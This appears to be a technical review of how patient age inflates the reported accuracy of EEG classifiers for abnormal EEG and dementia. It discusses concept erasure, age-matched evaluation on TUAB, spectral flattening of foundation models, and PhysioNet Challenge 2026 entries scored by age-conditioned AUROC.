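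Shortcut testing evaluates a way of training rather than one finished classifier, and requires many networks. All 125 networks learned from the same patients, so the p-values reflect random variation between training runs, not uncertainty about other patients. Brown and colleagues defined a shortcut more narrowly than most EEG researchers would, as an effect of age that makes performance more uneven without considerably improving it. For EEG, tracking the age-conditioned AUROC as well would make sense.

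### Erasing age from a representation

Linear erasure can test a finished classifier without retraining it. The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). It changes a representation as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict the chosen quantity better than chance. For a single quantity such as age, the general method described by Lin and colleagues reduces to a simple formula:

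$$x' = x - \frac{\text{Cov}(x, a)}{\text{Var}(\hat{a})}\,(\hat{a} - \bar{a}).$$

Here $x$ is the original representation, $a$ is true age with average $\bar{a}$, and $\hat{a}$ is the age that a linear probe predicts from $x$. In effect, LEACE regresses each number in the representation on predicted age and subtracts the part that the regression explains. The researcher then runs the rest of the classifier on $x'$ and measures how much its score changes.

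*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* used a simplified version of LEACE to test whether models use the features they encode. It covered three models, five tasks and 63 standard EEG features, such as band power, or 945 combinations in all. A probe found the feature in 847 of them. In 648 of those, erasing the feature reduced performance significantly and by more than erasing random directions did. In the other 199, almost a quarter of those encoded, the study did not find that the model used the feature.

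Age was not among the 63 features. Measures of the frequency spectrum were among the features the models used most consistently, and many of these measures change with age. The 648 figure may overstate how many features matter separately, because EEG features are correlated and erasing one also removes part of others. Erasing a random direction doesn't control for this.

The same problem is serious for age when patients are older than controls. Suppose a representation consists of one number that detects dementia and isn't otherwise affected by age. That number would still predict age in CAUEEG because the dementia patients are older. LEACE would erase it completely, and the fall in accuracy would look like proof that the classifier relied on age. To avoid this, the researcher can fit the erasure on controls only or on a set in which age and diagnosis are uncorrelated.

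Lin and colleagues met an extreme form of this problem when they erased personal identity. In the Alzheimer's data, a linear probe on LaBraM's representation identified people with 93 percent accuracy before the erasure and 0.3 percent after it. But each person has only one diagnosis, so erasing the differences between people also erased the difference between patients and controls, and the effect on diagnostic accuracy was uninformative. Age is a single quantity, so erasing it needn't remove all differences between people.

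Linear erasure can also leave nonlinear traces. After Lin and colleagues erased identity from REVE's representation of the sleep-deprivation data, a small neural network still identified the right person 56 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent by chance. In its review of earlier work, *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical imaging, also notes that bias may persist after directions are removed. These traces matter if later layers of a classifier can recover the missing information from them, but they matter less if the researcher erases age just before a final linear layer, which can only compute a weighted sum.

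### A combination that can give a firm answer

If a well-measured age-only baseline is close to chance, age can't explain a high score, and no further test is needed. Otherwise, the most convincing design combines erasure with an age-conditioned AUROC. The researcher fits the age erasure on control subjects, applies it to the test set, and measures both the overall and the age-conditioned AUROC before and after. Erasing random directions from the same representation provides a baseline for comparison.

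The classifier in the earlier example had an overall AUROC of 0.85 and an age-conditioned AUROC of about 0.70. If erasure removes only its age cue, the overall score should fall to about 0.70 while the age-conditioned score stays the same. Milder cases and less healthy controls can't explain that result, because the test set is identical before and after erasure. If the random erasures have little effect, the researcher can conclude that the classifier relied on age.

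If both scores fall, the erased information also helped to detect the disease, as it would if the classifier relied on alpha frequency. Age and disease then share a feature, and the experiment can't show whether that feature helped because of its link to age or to disease. If neither score changes, the classifier probably didn't use linear age information, as long as the confidence intervals are narrow and a new probe confirms that the erasure worked on the test set. A partial confounder test on the edited scores can check for remaining dependence on age, but it needs several hundred people to detect a small effect reliably.

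## How much do scores fall when normal and abnormal EEGs are matched on age?

The most direct evidence comes from TUAB, the Temple University Hospital archive. When Bindra and Panwar matched people with normal and abnormal recordings on age and sex, the average balanced accuracy of three neural networks fell from about 0.81 to 0.75. The networks lost only 13 to 21 percent of their margin above chance, but age is a fairly weak cue in this archive, so even a network that made full use of it would lose about that much.

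### Labels and ages in TUAB

TUAB is part of a collection of 26,846 clinical EEGs recorded at the hospital between 2002 and 2017, according to *Electroencephalography (EEG) Resources*, the web page of ISIP, the Temple University group that distributes the data. Neurologists wrote a report on each EEG, including whether they judged it normal. A program extracted these judgments and students checked them, according to *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025).

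The archive has 1,521 normal and 1,472 abnormal recordings, each longer than 15 minutes. Most studies use the official split described in ISIP's *TUH Abnormal EEG Corpus* (2024), the documentation for the current release. It has 2,717 training recordings from 2,076 people and 276 evaluation recordings from 253 other people. In the training set, 54 people have both a normal and an abnormal recording.

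ISIP reports that its reviewers agreed with the neurologists' reports on at least 99 percent of recordings. In 2020, Gemein and colleagues suggested that agreement was so high because the reviewers were students who already knew the diagnoses. In two older studies, pairs of neurologists agreed on 86 and 88 percent of EEGs. If TUAB's labels are about as uncertain, no classifier can score much above 90 percent on them.

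Neurologists also take some account of age when they label EEGs. Gemein and colleagues found more than 100 reports with a comment such as "Normal EEG for this age". A neurologist may therefore accept a slower alpha rhythm as normal in an older patient. Gemein and colleagues also note that age could bias labels the other way, since doctors who expect more disease in older patients may be quicker to call their EEGs abnormal.

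ISIP's documentation counts people by age and label, and the share with abnormal recordings rises steeply with age in both parts of the split:

| Age | Evaluation set: abnormal / normal | Share abnormal | Training set: abnormal / normal | Share abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 8 / 31 | 21% | 105 / 281 | 27% |
| 30–49 | 30 / 64 | 32% | 231 / 493 | 32% |
| 50–69 | 34 / 40 | 46% | 372 / 376 | 50% |
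| 70 and over | 33 / 13 | 72% | 185 / 87 | 68% |

(The documentation lists 368 people with normal training recordings in their forties, but its own total requires 268, which is the number used here.)

Based on counts in ten-year age bands, the average age in the evaluation set is about 58 for people with abnormal recordings and 45 for people with normal ones. Age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.69, and calling everyone over 50 abnormal would give a balanced accuracy of 0.64. In the training set, the age gap is about ten years instead of 13, and age alone would give an AUROC of 0.66.

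The 13-year gap in TUAB is larger than the one in CAUEEG, but age is a weaker cue in TUAB because it varies much more within each group, with a standard deviation of about 18 years. This wide spread also means that a network can use the cue without estimating age very precisely. Gemein and colleagues later achieved an average error of 6.6 years on normal recordings. If the errors were the same in both groups, age estimated that accurately would still separate normal from abnormal recordings with an AUROC of about 0.68.

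Users of the archive can easily miss the age gap. TUAB is roughly balanced by sex but not by age, yet *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* calls it "demographically balanced". *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (Dou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists participants' ages and sexes for most of its datasets but leaves both blank for TUAB.

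### Does it help to give a classifier the patient's age?

Before anyone had published age-matched scores, researchers studied the role of age by adding it to the classifier's inputs. Gemein and colleagues did this in 2020, after warning that models trained on TUAB might use age as a proxy for pathology. Their neural networks and their classifiers based on 8,631 hand-designed features were nearly all between 81 and 86 percent accurate. Adding age and sex raised the cross-validated accuracy of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 83.1 to 83.25 percent. Adding them to the best neural network also brought little improvement.

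*Automatic detection of abnormal EEG signals using multiscale features with ensemble learning* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger gain from adding age on the same archive. Its classifier, CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, correctly classified 85.14 percent of the 276 evaluation recordings without age and 89.13 percent with it.

That gain of four percentage points is 11 recordings, so chance may account for some of it. The choice of test data also matters. When Wu and colleagues cross-validated the version with age on the whole archive, its accuracy was only 81.39 percent. The official evaluation set seems to be easier than the rest of TUAB, and age is a slightly stronger cue there, but Gemein and colleagues measured the effect of age by cross-validation within the training set. Their random forest may also have made little use of age because it was one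 of thousands of features, and a random forest usually considers only a random selection of features at each branch.

Neither experiment can show whether a classifier uses age as a shortcut. If adding age doesn't help, age might be irrelevant, or the classifier might already have inferred it from the EEG. If it does help, the classifier might be using age as a shortcut, or it might be comparing each EEG with what is normal at that age, as the neurologists did.

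### Scores before and after matching

In their 2026 audit, Bindra and Panwar tested the role of age by pairing normal and abnormal EEGs from patients of the same sex who were no more than five years apart in age. They matched within the official split, which gave 834 pairs from the training set and 87 from the evaluation set.

They tested three convolutional networks that are common in EEG research (EEGNet, ShallowFBCSPNet and Deep4Net), using 20-second windows of the signal. They also tested ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, on the power spectrum. The table gives balanced accuracy with 95 percent intervals where the audit reports them:

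| Model | All 253 people | 174 matched people | Fall | Share of margin above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 0.804 (0.765–0.843) | 0.740 (0.688–0.789) | 0.064 | 21% |
| ShallowFBCSPNet | 0.796 (0.755–0.836) | 0.758 (0.708–0.807) | 0.038 | 13% |
| Deep4Net | 0.816 (0.777–0.854) | 0.764 (0.714–0.811) | 0.052 | 16% |
| Ridge regression | 0.752 | 0.715 | 0.037 | 15% |

All four scores fell, but the falls aren't independent evidence, because every model was tested on the same people. The networks' intervals before and after matching overlap, but this doesn't show whether the falls are real, because the matched people are a subset of the full group. If the same trained networks were scored on both groups, the interval around each fall would be roughly ±0.03, and all three networks' falls would be distinguishable from zero. If Bindra and Panwar trained new networks for the matched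 comparison, the interval could be as wide as ±0.06, and only EEGNet's fall would be close to significant.

It isn't clear which of these they did. The article describes forming 834 training pairs but doesn't state that any model was trained on them. Retraining seems likely, because the training pairs would otherwise have had no purpose. If the networks were retrained, they learned from about a fifth fewer people, which could explain some of the fall. The matched scores also wouldn't show how much an existing network depends on age.

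Matching also removed 18 people with abnormal recordings and 61 with normal ones. The 18 were probably mostly elderly, since the evaluation set has 33 people aged 70 or over with abnormal recordings and only 13 with normal ones. Some pairs may be less well matched than they appear, because Bindra and Panwar took ages from the file headers, which in an earlier release sometimes differed from other records. The headers have since changed, so the current release may have fewer errors.

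#### How large a fall should we expect?

A fall of 0.05 might suggest that the networks hardly used age. The formulas for independent, normally distributed scores suggest otherwise. The three networks had an average balanced accuracy of 0.805, which corresponds to a $d_{\text{overall}}$ of about 1.72. Age has a $d$ of 0.71 in the evaluation set. If the networks combined age with signs of disease in the best possible way, the disease signal would have a $d$ of $\sqrt{1.72^2 - 0.71^2} \approx 1.57$. In a matched set where ages are still widely spread, the balanced accuracy of such a classifier with one cut-off would be

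$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{disease}}^2}{2\,d_{\text{overall}}}\right) = \Phi(0.71) \approx 0.76.$$

The observed average after matching was 0.754, so scores fell about as much as they would if the networks had made full use of age. The falls don't prove that the networks used age, since smaller training sets or harder cases could have the same effect. But a small fall in TUAB is not evidence that a network makes no use of age, because the disease signal in this archive is much stronger than the age cue. The same network's score could fall far more in a dataset where the disease is harder to detect or the ages overlap less.

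#### Comparing models

Differences between models on TUAB are often smaller than the change caused by matching on age. In *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), the foundation model CBraMod had an average accuracy of 79.98 percent, and ShallowConv, a small network trained from scratch, had 79.81. Dou and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 81.71 percent for their new foundation model and 80.74 for the best conventional network. These scores are not age-matched, so a lead of one percentage point could come from inferring age from the EEG slightly more accurately.

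Matching on age can also change how models rank. In Bindra and Panwar's results, EEGNet was slightly ahead of ShallowFBCSPNet before matching and slightly behind it afterwards, although neither difference is larger than the uncertainty. Their study appears to be the only age-matched comparison on TUAB from 2025 or 2026, and it doesn't include matched scores for any foundation model.

### Removing the aperiodic component

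Bindra and Panwar's main question was how much these models depend on the aperiodic component, which changes with age. They trained each network on ordinary recordings and then tested it on recordings in which they had flattened this background. The procedure for each window and electrode was:

1. Fit a straight line $L(f) = b - \chi \log_{10} f$ to the logarithm of the power spectrum.
2. Split the signal into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform, which gives each wave a size $|X(f)|$ and a phase $\varphi(f)$, its position in time.
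3. Divide each wave's size by the size the fitted background would give it, and leave the phase alone.
4. Add the waves back together and rescale the result to the original overall strength.

In symbols, the third step is

$$\tilde{X}_{\text{flat}}(f) = \frac{|X(f)|}{a(f)}\, e^{i\varphi(f)}, \qquad a(f) = 10^{\frac{1}{2}\left(L(f) - \bar{L}\right)},$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average of $L$ over the frequencies concerned. The half is there because power is the square of size. With an exponent of 1.5, flattening enlarges the waves at 20 Hz by a factor of about 5.7 relative to those at 2 Hz. An alpha peak remains as a peak above the now level background.

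Taking a signal apart and rebuilding it could itself worsen a network's performance. Bindra and Panwar therefore used a sham control, in which the signal went through the same steps but the size of every wave stayed the same. This had almost no effect on any of the conventional networks.

The sham can't rule out every kind of damage, because it doesn't reproduce the fast activity in a flattened EEG, which, including any muscle noise, is much stronger than anything the network saw in training. Results on other tasks are somewhat reassuring, because they show that flattening doesn't make recordings unreadable in general. Flattening reduced EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 0.939 to 0.502 at telling wakefulness from sleep, but it had no significant effect on telling two stages of sleep apart, and it reduced EEGNet's score only from 0.744 to 0.739 at telling which fist a person was imagining moving.

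On TUAB, flattening lowered every model's score, both among all 253 people and among those matched on age and sex:

| Model | Fall after flattening, all people | Fall after flattening, matched people |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 0.097 (0.050–0.144) | 0.087 (0.012–0.156) |
| ShallowFBCSPNet | 0.070 (0.020–0.119) | 0.082 (0.019–0.145) |
| Deep4Net | 0.129 (0.075–0.184) | 0.213 (0.117–0.302) |
| Ridge regression | 0.160 | 0.148 |

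Even so, the smooth aperiodic background was not the networks' main source of information. Bindra and Panwar also tried the opposite manipulation, removing the peaks but keeping the background and the phases. Among all 253 people, the three networks scored 0.574 to 0.578 on these recordings, compared with 0.687 to 0.727 on the flattened recordings, which lacked the aperiodic background.

Changes in equipment or hospital practice over the years could also alter the background. To check this, Bindra and Panwar split the recordings into two periods, 2009–2011 and 2012–2013, and repeated the ridge regression. Flattening lowered its score by 0.118 in the earlier period and 0.204 in the later one. When they trained on one period and tested on the other, the score fell by 0.146 and 0.164. Differences between the two periods therefore can't fully explain the drop.

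#### Foundation models

Pretraining on large collections of EEG did not make models independent of the aperiodic component. Bindra and Panwar adapted seven foundation models to TUAB, and six gave interpretable results:

| Foundation model | Balanced accuracy | After flattening | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 0.802 | 0.692 | 0.110 |
| CBraMod | 0.770 | 0.677 | 0.093 |
| LaBraM | 0.786 | 0.711 | 0.075 |
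| EEGPT | 0.801 | 0.727 | 0.075 |
| EEGMamba | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.066 |
| REVE | 0.780 | 0.723 | 0.057 |

All six falls were statistically significant. The seventh model, BENDR, scored 0.781 on the original recordings and 0.500 after the sham, so its sharp drop after flattening is not evidence about the aperiodic component. Bindra and Panwar suggest that BENDR is unusually sensitive to small details of the waveform.

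On TUAB, the foundation models' scores fell no more than those of the conventional networks, even though there is a theoretical reason to expect foundation models to favour the aperiodic background. Many of them learn by reconstructing missing parts of a recording, and *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models* argues that this suits EEG poorly because the aperiodic background has much more power than the rhythms. None of the foundation models beat Deep4Net's 0.816 on the original recordings.

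Bindra and Panwar recommend that rankings of foundation models include scores on flattened recordings. These scores would show which models rely on the background, but a ranking would also need age-matched scores to show whether the models use it to detect disease or to estimate age.

### Does the aperiodic component reflect age, disease or both?

Bindra and Panwar conclude that in TUAB the aperiodic component carries information about both age and pathology. Their evidence that it carries information about pathology is reasonably good. Flattening the slope of the spectrum lowered the scores of all three networks even in the matched set, and none of the intervals includes zero. If a network used the slope only to judge age, flattening it should have done little harm in that set, because the slope would have been almost no help there. The main reservation is that some of the loss may come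 from the unnatural look of a flattened EEG.

The evidence that the networks relied on age-related differences in slope is weaker. If they had gained much of their advantage from these differences, flattening should have lowered their scores less after matching. The drop was only about 0.01 smaller for EEGNet and the ridge regression, and it was larger for the other two networks. The abstract's statement that controls for age and sex "reduced" the effect therefore fits only two of the four models. These results don't show that any network used the slope to estimate age, although it remains possible. The networks could also have inferred age from features that flattening leaves in place, such as the slowing of the alpha rhythm.

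An analysis of predicted age also suggests that TUAB contains signs of pathology beyond age. In the 2024 journal version of *Brain Age Revisited*, Gemein and colleagues report that the gap between predicted and actual age distinguished normal from pathological EEGs with a balanced accuracy of 61.1 percent, significantly better than chance. This figure replaces the 53.4 percent in their 2023 preprint. They corrected the gap for its usual dependence on age, so a tendency to call older people abnormal should not produce this result, though an imperfect correction could account for some of it. The gap captures only a small part of what a classifier can find, since networks trained directly on the labels reach about 86 percent.

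## How much of the reported accuracy for dementia and cognitive impairment is due to age?

Age predicts dementia better than it predicts an abnormal EEG, so the accuracy of dementia classifiers can fall further when age is removed as a cue. In the PhysioNet Challenge 2026, seven systems that predicted cognitive impairment from sleep recordings lost between 14 and 80 percent of their margin above chance when the scoring compared only people of nearly the same age. The evidence on waking EEG is less direct.

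### The PhysioNet Challenge 2026

The Challenge recordings come from Stanford, Emory, Kaiser Permanente, Mass General Brigham and Beth Israel Deaconess. PhysioNet released the data from three of the five for training. It kept the other two hidden, one for validation and one for the final test. Teams could submit up to ten scored entries in the official phase and saw a validation score for each. All the scores below are validation scores. Teams could use them to choose between their own systems, so the best ones may be slightly too high.

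The labels come from diagnosis codes in medical records. Patients have at least two codes for mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or dementia, recorded at least a week apart, and the first code appears between one and six years after the sleep study. Controls have no such code at any time and have clinical encounters for at least six years after the study. The rule for controls probably widens the age gap, because it excludes anyone who died within six years of the study, and most of those people were probably old.

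The contest began in February 2026 with different rules. According to the opening announcement from PhysioNet (2026) and its replies to entrants, the first metric was an ordinary AUROC. Patients were people diagnosed three to seven years after the study, and controls needed at least seven years of data. The formula "age / 100" ranked first in this phase. In April, the organisers replied to Ivan H (2026) in *Scoring metrics for this year's challenge*, asking entrants to report any oddities and saying they might already know of some or have left them in deliberately. In June they changed the data and labels and began ranking entries by age-conditioned AUROC, which counts only patient-control pairs whose ages are within two years of each other. The formula's score of 0.817 therefore can't be compared directly with scores from the official phase.

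### Seven systems scored both ways

Several teams reported both kinds of AUROC, including two not mentioned above. Saini, Thanaviratananich and Araujo, in *Deep Learning of Multimodal Features Derived from Raw Polysomnography for Cognitive Impairment*, trained a neural network on 105 features computed for every 30 seconds of the night. Fischer, Boehi and colleagues, in *Age-Residualized Physiological Biomarkers and Gradient-Boosted Trees for Predicting Cognitive Impairment from Polysomnography*, used decision trees on summaries of the whole night.

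| System | Overall AUROC | Age-conditioned AUROC | Share of margin above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romagnoli and colleagues | 0.837 | 0.636 | 60% |
| Cha and colleagues (team NLICA) | 0.835 | 0.736 | 30% |
| Fischer and colleagues | 0.802 | 0.669 | 44% |
| Xu | 0.790 | 0.748 | 14% |
| Ehrlich and colleagues (raw signals) | 0.785 | 0.612 | 61% |
| Nejedly and colleagues | 0.770 | 0.554 | 80% |
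| Saini and colleagues | 0.758 | 0.696 | 24% |

A system's overall AUROC is a poor guide to how well it distinguishes between people of the same age. Of the seven systems, the one with the highest overall AUROC ranks fifth on age-conditioned AUROC, and the one with the lowest overall AUROC ranks third.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the strength of the age cue in the official phase. When a classifier combines age with an independent sign of disease, the square of its overall separation $d$ can't exceed the sum of the squares for age and disease. The two scores of Romagnoli and colleagues correspond to a $d$ of 1.39 overall and 0.49 among people of the same age. Age must then have contributed a $d$ of at least $\sqrt{1.39^2 - 0.49^2} \approx 1.30$, which on its own gives an AUROC of about 0.82. This assumes bell-shaped scores and a disease signal that is equally strong at every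 age, and it ignores sampling error. If the estimate is about right, five of the seven systems did worse overall than a program that reported only the person's age would have.

### Team NLICA

In its entry, NLICA, a South Korean company, tried to remove age from a system that already worked fairly well. Cha and colleagues trained the system on 6,600 sleep studies, of which 498 (7.5 percent) were from patients. Its final score is the average of two parts. One is an ensemble of 30 tree-based models that use features of the EEG, the automated sleep annotations and demographics. The other is a small neural network that processes the EEG directly in 30-second segments.

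The team's age adjustment affected only the first part. Cha and colleagues set the age input to zero and subtracted from each of 272 features the linear trend with age that they found in the controls. They submitted the system with and without the adjustment:

| Validation metric | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Age-conditioned AUROC | 0.720 | 0.736 |
| Overall AUROC | 0.836 | 0.835 |
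| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.322 | 0.302 |
| Reward | 0.146 | 0.172 |

The overall AUROC barely moved, and age still helped the adjusted system a good deal. A classifier score unrelated to age within each group would have about the same AUROC with and without conditioning on age, but NLICA's two AUROCs still differ by 0.099. One likely route is the neural network, which could still use signs of age in the raw EEG. The adjusted features also kept some relation to age. Among the controls, their median rank correlation with age fell by about 80 percent, but a tenth of the features still had correlations above roughly 0.1.

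The classifier may instead be detecting a real sign of future impairment that, like slow alpha, also becomes more common in healthy ageing. The two AUROCs are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

By the estimate above, a system with NLICA's age-conditioned score would reach about 0.87 overall if it also made the best use of age. NLICA reached 0.835, so it appears to have used less age information than was available.

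The gain of 0.016 from the adjustment may be partly luck. Both entries were scored on the same people, which makes the difference more precise than either score, but the team couldn't compute an interval for it because the organisers keep the validation labels hidden. Fischer and colleagues estimated an interval of about 0.62 to 0.84 for a single age-conditioned score on an internal test set of similar size. NLICA's age-conditioned AUROC was also lower in cross-validation, averaging 0.694 when Cha and colleagues held out each training hospital in turn.

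### When an age adjustment supplies age

Fischer and colleagues also tried to adjust for age, with the opposite result. Their simplest entry used 136 physiological features and had an AUROC of 0.764 overall and 0.685 age-conditioned. They then added age-adjusted versions of 23 features and averaged 15 models instead of one. The overall AUROC rose to 0.802, but the age-conditioned AUROC fell to 0.669.

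The construction of the new features offers an explanation. The 136 original features did not include age. Each adjusted feature is

$$r = \frac{x - (\alpha \cdot \text{age} + \beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the original feature, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe its trend with age, and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. The classifier received both $x$ and $r$, and from those two numbers it is possible to calculate the person's exact age:

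$$\text{age} = \frac{x - \beta - \sigma r}{\alpha}.$$

So the adjustment gave the classifier access to a new variable. Decision trees can't do this arithmetic directly, but they can approximate it by splitting on both features. Cha and colleagues avoided the problem in their tree-based models by replacing the original features with the adjusted ones instead of keeping both. The new variable is only a plausible explanation for the Fischer result, because the switch to 15 models happened at the same time and a fall of 0.016 could easily be chance.

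Training on pairs of similar age doesn't guarantee a good result either. Ehrlich and colleagues built a transformer that used automated sleep annotations and penalised it for misranking such pairs, but its age-conditioned AUROC on the hidden validation set was only 0.562. Their best entry, a much simpler logistic regression on demographics and 36 summaries of the night, such as the time spent in each sleep stage, scored 0.703.

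Xu had the highest age-conditioned score in the table, 0.748, but doesn't know which version of the program the organisers scored. The program was designed to return an earlier, simpler model if it ran out of time, and the organisers did not return the fitted model. The full version used the time each record was created in the database. Controls need six years of follow-up, whereas a patient may be diagnosed after one year, so the date of a study could help to predict the label. A two-year age limit would not remove that shortcut. Xu recommends testing the system without the creation time before anyone uses it at a new hospital.

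### Yes-or-no decisions

A doctor who uses such a system has to decide whom to refer, and the Challenge's second metric scores those decisions. It weights them by $p_a$, the share of patients among people of age $a$, so that age alone earns nothing. The best strategy for earning this reward is simple. Suppose a system estimates that someone has a probability $P$ of being a patient. Calling that person a patient earns $P/p_a - 1$ points on average, and calling them a control earns $(1-P)/(1-p_a) - 1$. The first is larger whenever

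$$P > p_a.$$

The system should therefore flag people whose risk is above average for their age. For example, if 2 percent of 55-year-olds and 20 percent of 80-year-olds are patients, it should flag a 55-year-old with a risk of 4 percent but not an 80-year-old with a risk of 15 percent.

A system therefore needs a person's age to make good decisions, even though age can't improve its ranking. *Screening for Cognitive Impairment from Sleep Architecture*, by Singh, Jha and colleagues, describes an entry designed around this conflict. One part removed the effect of age and produced the ranking, and another kept age and made the decisions. The entry's age-conditioned AUROC was 0.597.

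Most teams used a single cut-off for everyone, which lowered their rewards. NLICA flagged the 10 percent of people with the highest scores and got a reward of 0.172. With the same ranking and a suitable cut-off at each age, it could have got about 0.34, if its scores follow a bell curve. Fischer and colleagues flagged only people whose estimated risk was above 50 percent. Because only about 8 percent of people were patients, hardly anyone reached that level, and the reward was 0.007 despite an age-conditioned AUROC of 0.669. A low reward can therefore come from a badly chosen cut-off as well as from a weak disease signal.

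### How much of the remaining signal comes from the EEG?

An age-conditioned AUROC of 0.7 may come partly from information other than brain activity. Muñoz Pérez and colleagues found that sex, body mass index and race gave 0.582 in the Challenge's training data without any recording. Most entries included at least some of these variables.

The best evidence that EEG matters comes from Saini and colleagues. They retrained their network with one type of signal removed at a time, using three-fold cross-validation on a smaller set of recordings. Without the EEG, the age-conditioned AUROC fell from 0.670 to 0.551. Removing muscle activity, heart rate, blood oxygen or the automated annotations had much smaller effects. Some of the EEG's contribution could have come from features that identify the hospital, because data from the same hospital, though not the same person, could appear in both the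 training and test sets.

Systems that do better across the training hospitals can do worse at a new one. Nagaputra and colleagues compared three systems, first by holding out each training hospital in turn and then on the hidden validation hospital. The system that used EEG from one stage of sleep came first in the first comparison, at 0.662, and last in the second, at 0.563. A mixture of models moved from second place to first. Romagnoli and colleagues revised their system, and the new version scored higher across the training hospitals (0.626 against 0.520) but slightly lower on the hidden one (0.614 against 0.636). We can learn little from differences of this size about which system detects the disease best.

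Another study found information beyond demographics in sleep EEG. Ganglberger (2026) trained a deep network to summarise a night's EEG as a single brain health score. These scores classified disease with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75, compared with only 0.50 to 0.55 for demographic baselines, so age can't account for much of their performance.

### Waking EEG: two datasets with different age gaps

Studies of waking EEG often use one of two public datasets. In CAUEEG, the dementia group is 11.5 years older than the normal group, and age alone gives an AUROC of about 0.82. The other, OpenNeuro ds004504, comes from Greece and has recordings of 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy controls. According to its documentation, the Alzheimer's patients are slightly younger on average than the controls (66.4 ± 7.9 years versus 67.9 ± 5.4).

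Predicting that older people are more likely to be patients would score about 0.44 on ds004504, which is worse than chance. The patients' ages vary more, so a classifier that flagged both the youngest and the oldest people as patients could score a little over 0.6. That is the most age could plausibly contribute, and such a rule would be hard to learn from only 65 people.

A high score on ds004504 is therefore better evidence of disease detection than the same score on CAUEEG. On Zare's Alzheimer's task, which appears to use the Greek recordings in ds004504, the classifier based on the foundation model BIOT had an AUROC of 0.836, well above what age could explain. Because the sample is small, that figure is uncertain by about 0.10 in each direction. It also doesn't show how well EEG would detect early dementia, because the Greek patients had fairly advanced disease. They averaged about 18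 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, compared with 30 for the controls.

Scores on CAUEEG are harder to interpret. *An Evidence-Aware Framework for EEG Microstate Analysis* reported scores of 0.778 to 0.814 for classifiers based on microstates, which are patterns of voltage across the scalp that stay roughly stable for a fraction of a second. The study compared 228 people with Alzheimer's disease with 272 normal controls, leaving out people with other dementias or subjective memory complaints. It also tested its microstate measures on healthy adults in two other datasets, and found that the measures were sensitive to age as well as to Alzheimer's disease. Classifiers that use such measures could therefore score higher on CAUEEG because of its age gap.

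If the ages in that subset resemble those in the whole cohort, an overall AUROC of 0.80 could correspond to anything from about 0.69 to 0.80 among people of the same age. It would be 0.80 if the classifier ignored age, and about 0.69 if the classifier estimated age from the EEG with an error of 8 years (SD) and combined that estimate optimally with signs of disease.

A score from an age-matched subset, like the one in *Impact of Recording Conditions and Feature Fusion on Dementia Classification*, would narrow this range. Another option is to adjust for age statistically.

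### An EEG difference that remains after adjustment for age

*Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (2026) made such an adjustment on 764 CAUEEG recordings, 458 from normal participants and 306 from people with dementia. This analysis examined how long changes in the strength of the alpha rhythm persist. It did not test a diagnostic classifier.

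The alpha rhythm constantly gets stronger and weaker. To measure the persistence of these changes, the study filtered each recording to 8–13 Hz, traced the strength of the rhythm over time, and added up its deviations from the average. It then divided the resulting curve into windows of length $s$, from 2 to about 24 seconds, and measured how far the curve strayed from a straight line in each. This fluctuation $F(s)$ grows with window length approximately as

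$$F(s) \propto s^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is called the DFA exponent, after detrended fluctuation analysis. A value of 0.5 means that the rhythm's strength at one moment doesn't help predict its strength much later. Higher values mean that strong periods tend to follow strong periods over many seconds.

The exponent averaged 0.810 in the normal group and 0.719 in the dementia group. If the exponents in both groups follow a bell curve, this difference corresponds to an AUROC of 0.73. In a regression that also included age and the prominence of the alpha peak, dementia was still associated with a lower exponent, by 0.425 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.291 to 0.570). Higher age was also associated with a lower exponent.

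By a rough calculation from the published figures, dementia accounts for a little over half of the original difference of about 0.79 standard deviations in the regression, age for about a third, and alpha prominence for the rest. The dementia part alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.63, or slightly more.

The age adjustment assumes that the exponent falls with age in a straight line and by the same amount in both groups. Because the groups differ in age by 11.5 years on average, the result depends on that assumption more than it would if they were matched. The study also had no information on sex or medication, and some drugs affect the EEG. It looked for the association in 79 people from BrainLat, a Latin American dataset, but could not adjust for age there because the ages were missing. The BrainLat estimate was close to zero (−0.061), with an interval from −0.530 to 0.404 that includes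 both the CAUEEG result and no effect.

The same study trained a classifier on the exponents from BrainLat's Alzheimer's patients and controls and tested it on CAUEEG, where it scored 0.652. Testing on a second dataset doesn't rule out a contribution from age. CAUEEG's groups are not matched for age and the exponent falls with age, so the age gap would have raised the score even if the classifier had learned nothing about age in training. The score was also not clearly better than chance once the study allowed for the small training set (p = 0.09).

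### When EEG features fail to predict age

Researchers with unmatched groups sometimes also defend their results by testing whether the classifier's EEG features can predict age. When the prediction fails, they conclude that age does not explain the classifier's accuracy. That follows if the features contain no information about age, but failing to predict age in a small sample is weak evidence of that.

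Testing features one at a time for correlation with age could miss an age cue that they carry together. Suppose a study has 50 people and a feature's measured correlation with age is zero. The 95 percent interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. If the age gap were as large as in CAUEEG, a feature with a correlation of 0.28 within each group would separate patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.60, even if the disease had no effect on the feature. Ten such features, with independent errors, could together reach 0.73.

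Predicting age from all the features together is a better test, but a regression with dozens of features and 50 people will often fail on new people even when the features contain plenty of information about age. The diagnostic classifier has the same shortage of data and may also be unable to learn the age cue. The memory-clinic network of Brookshire and colleagues, for example, made little use of a ten-year age gap. But researchers often select features because they separate patients from controls, and when the patients are older, this favours features that change with age.

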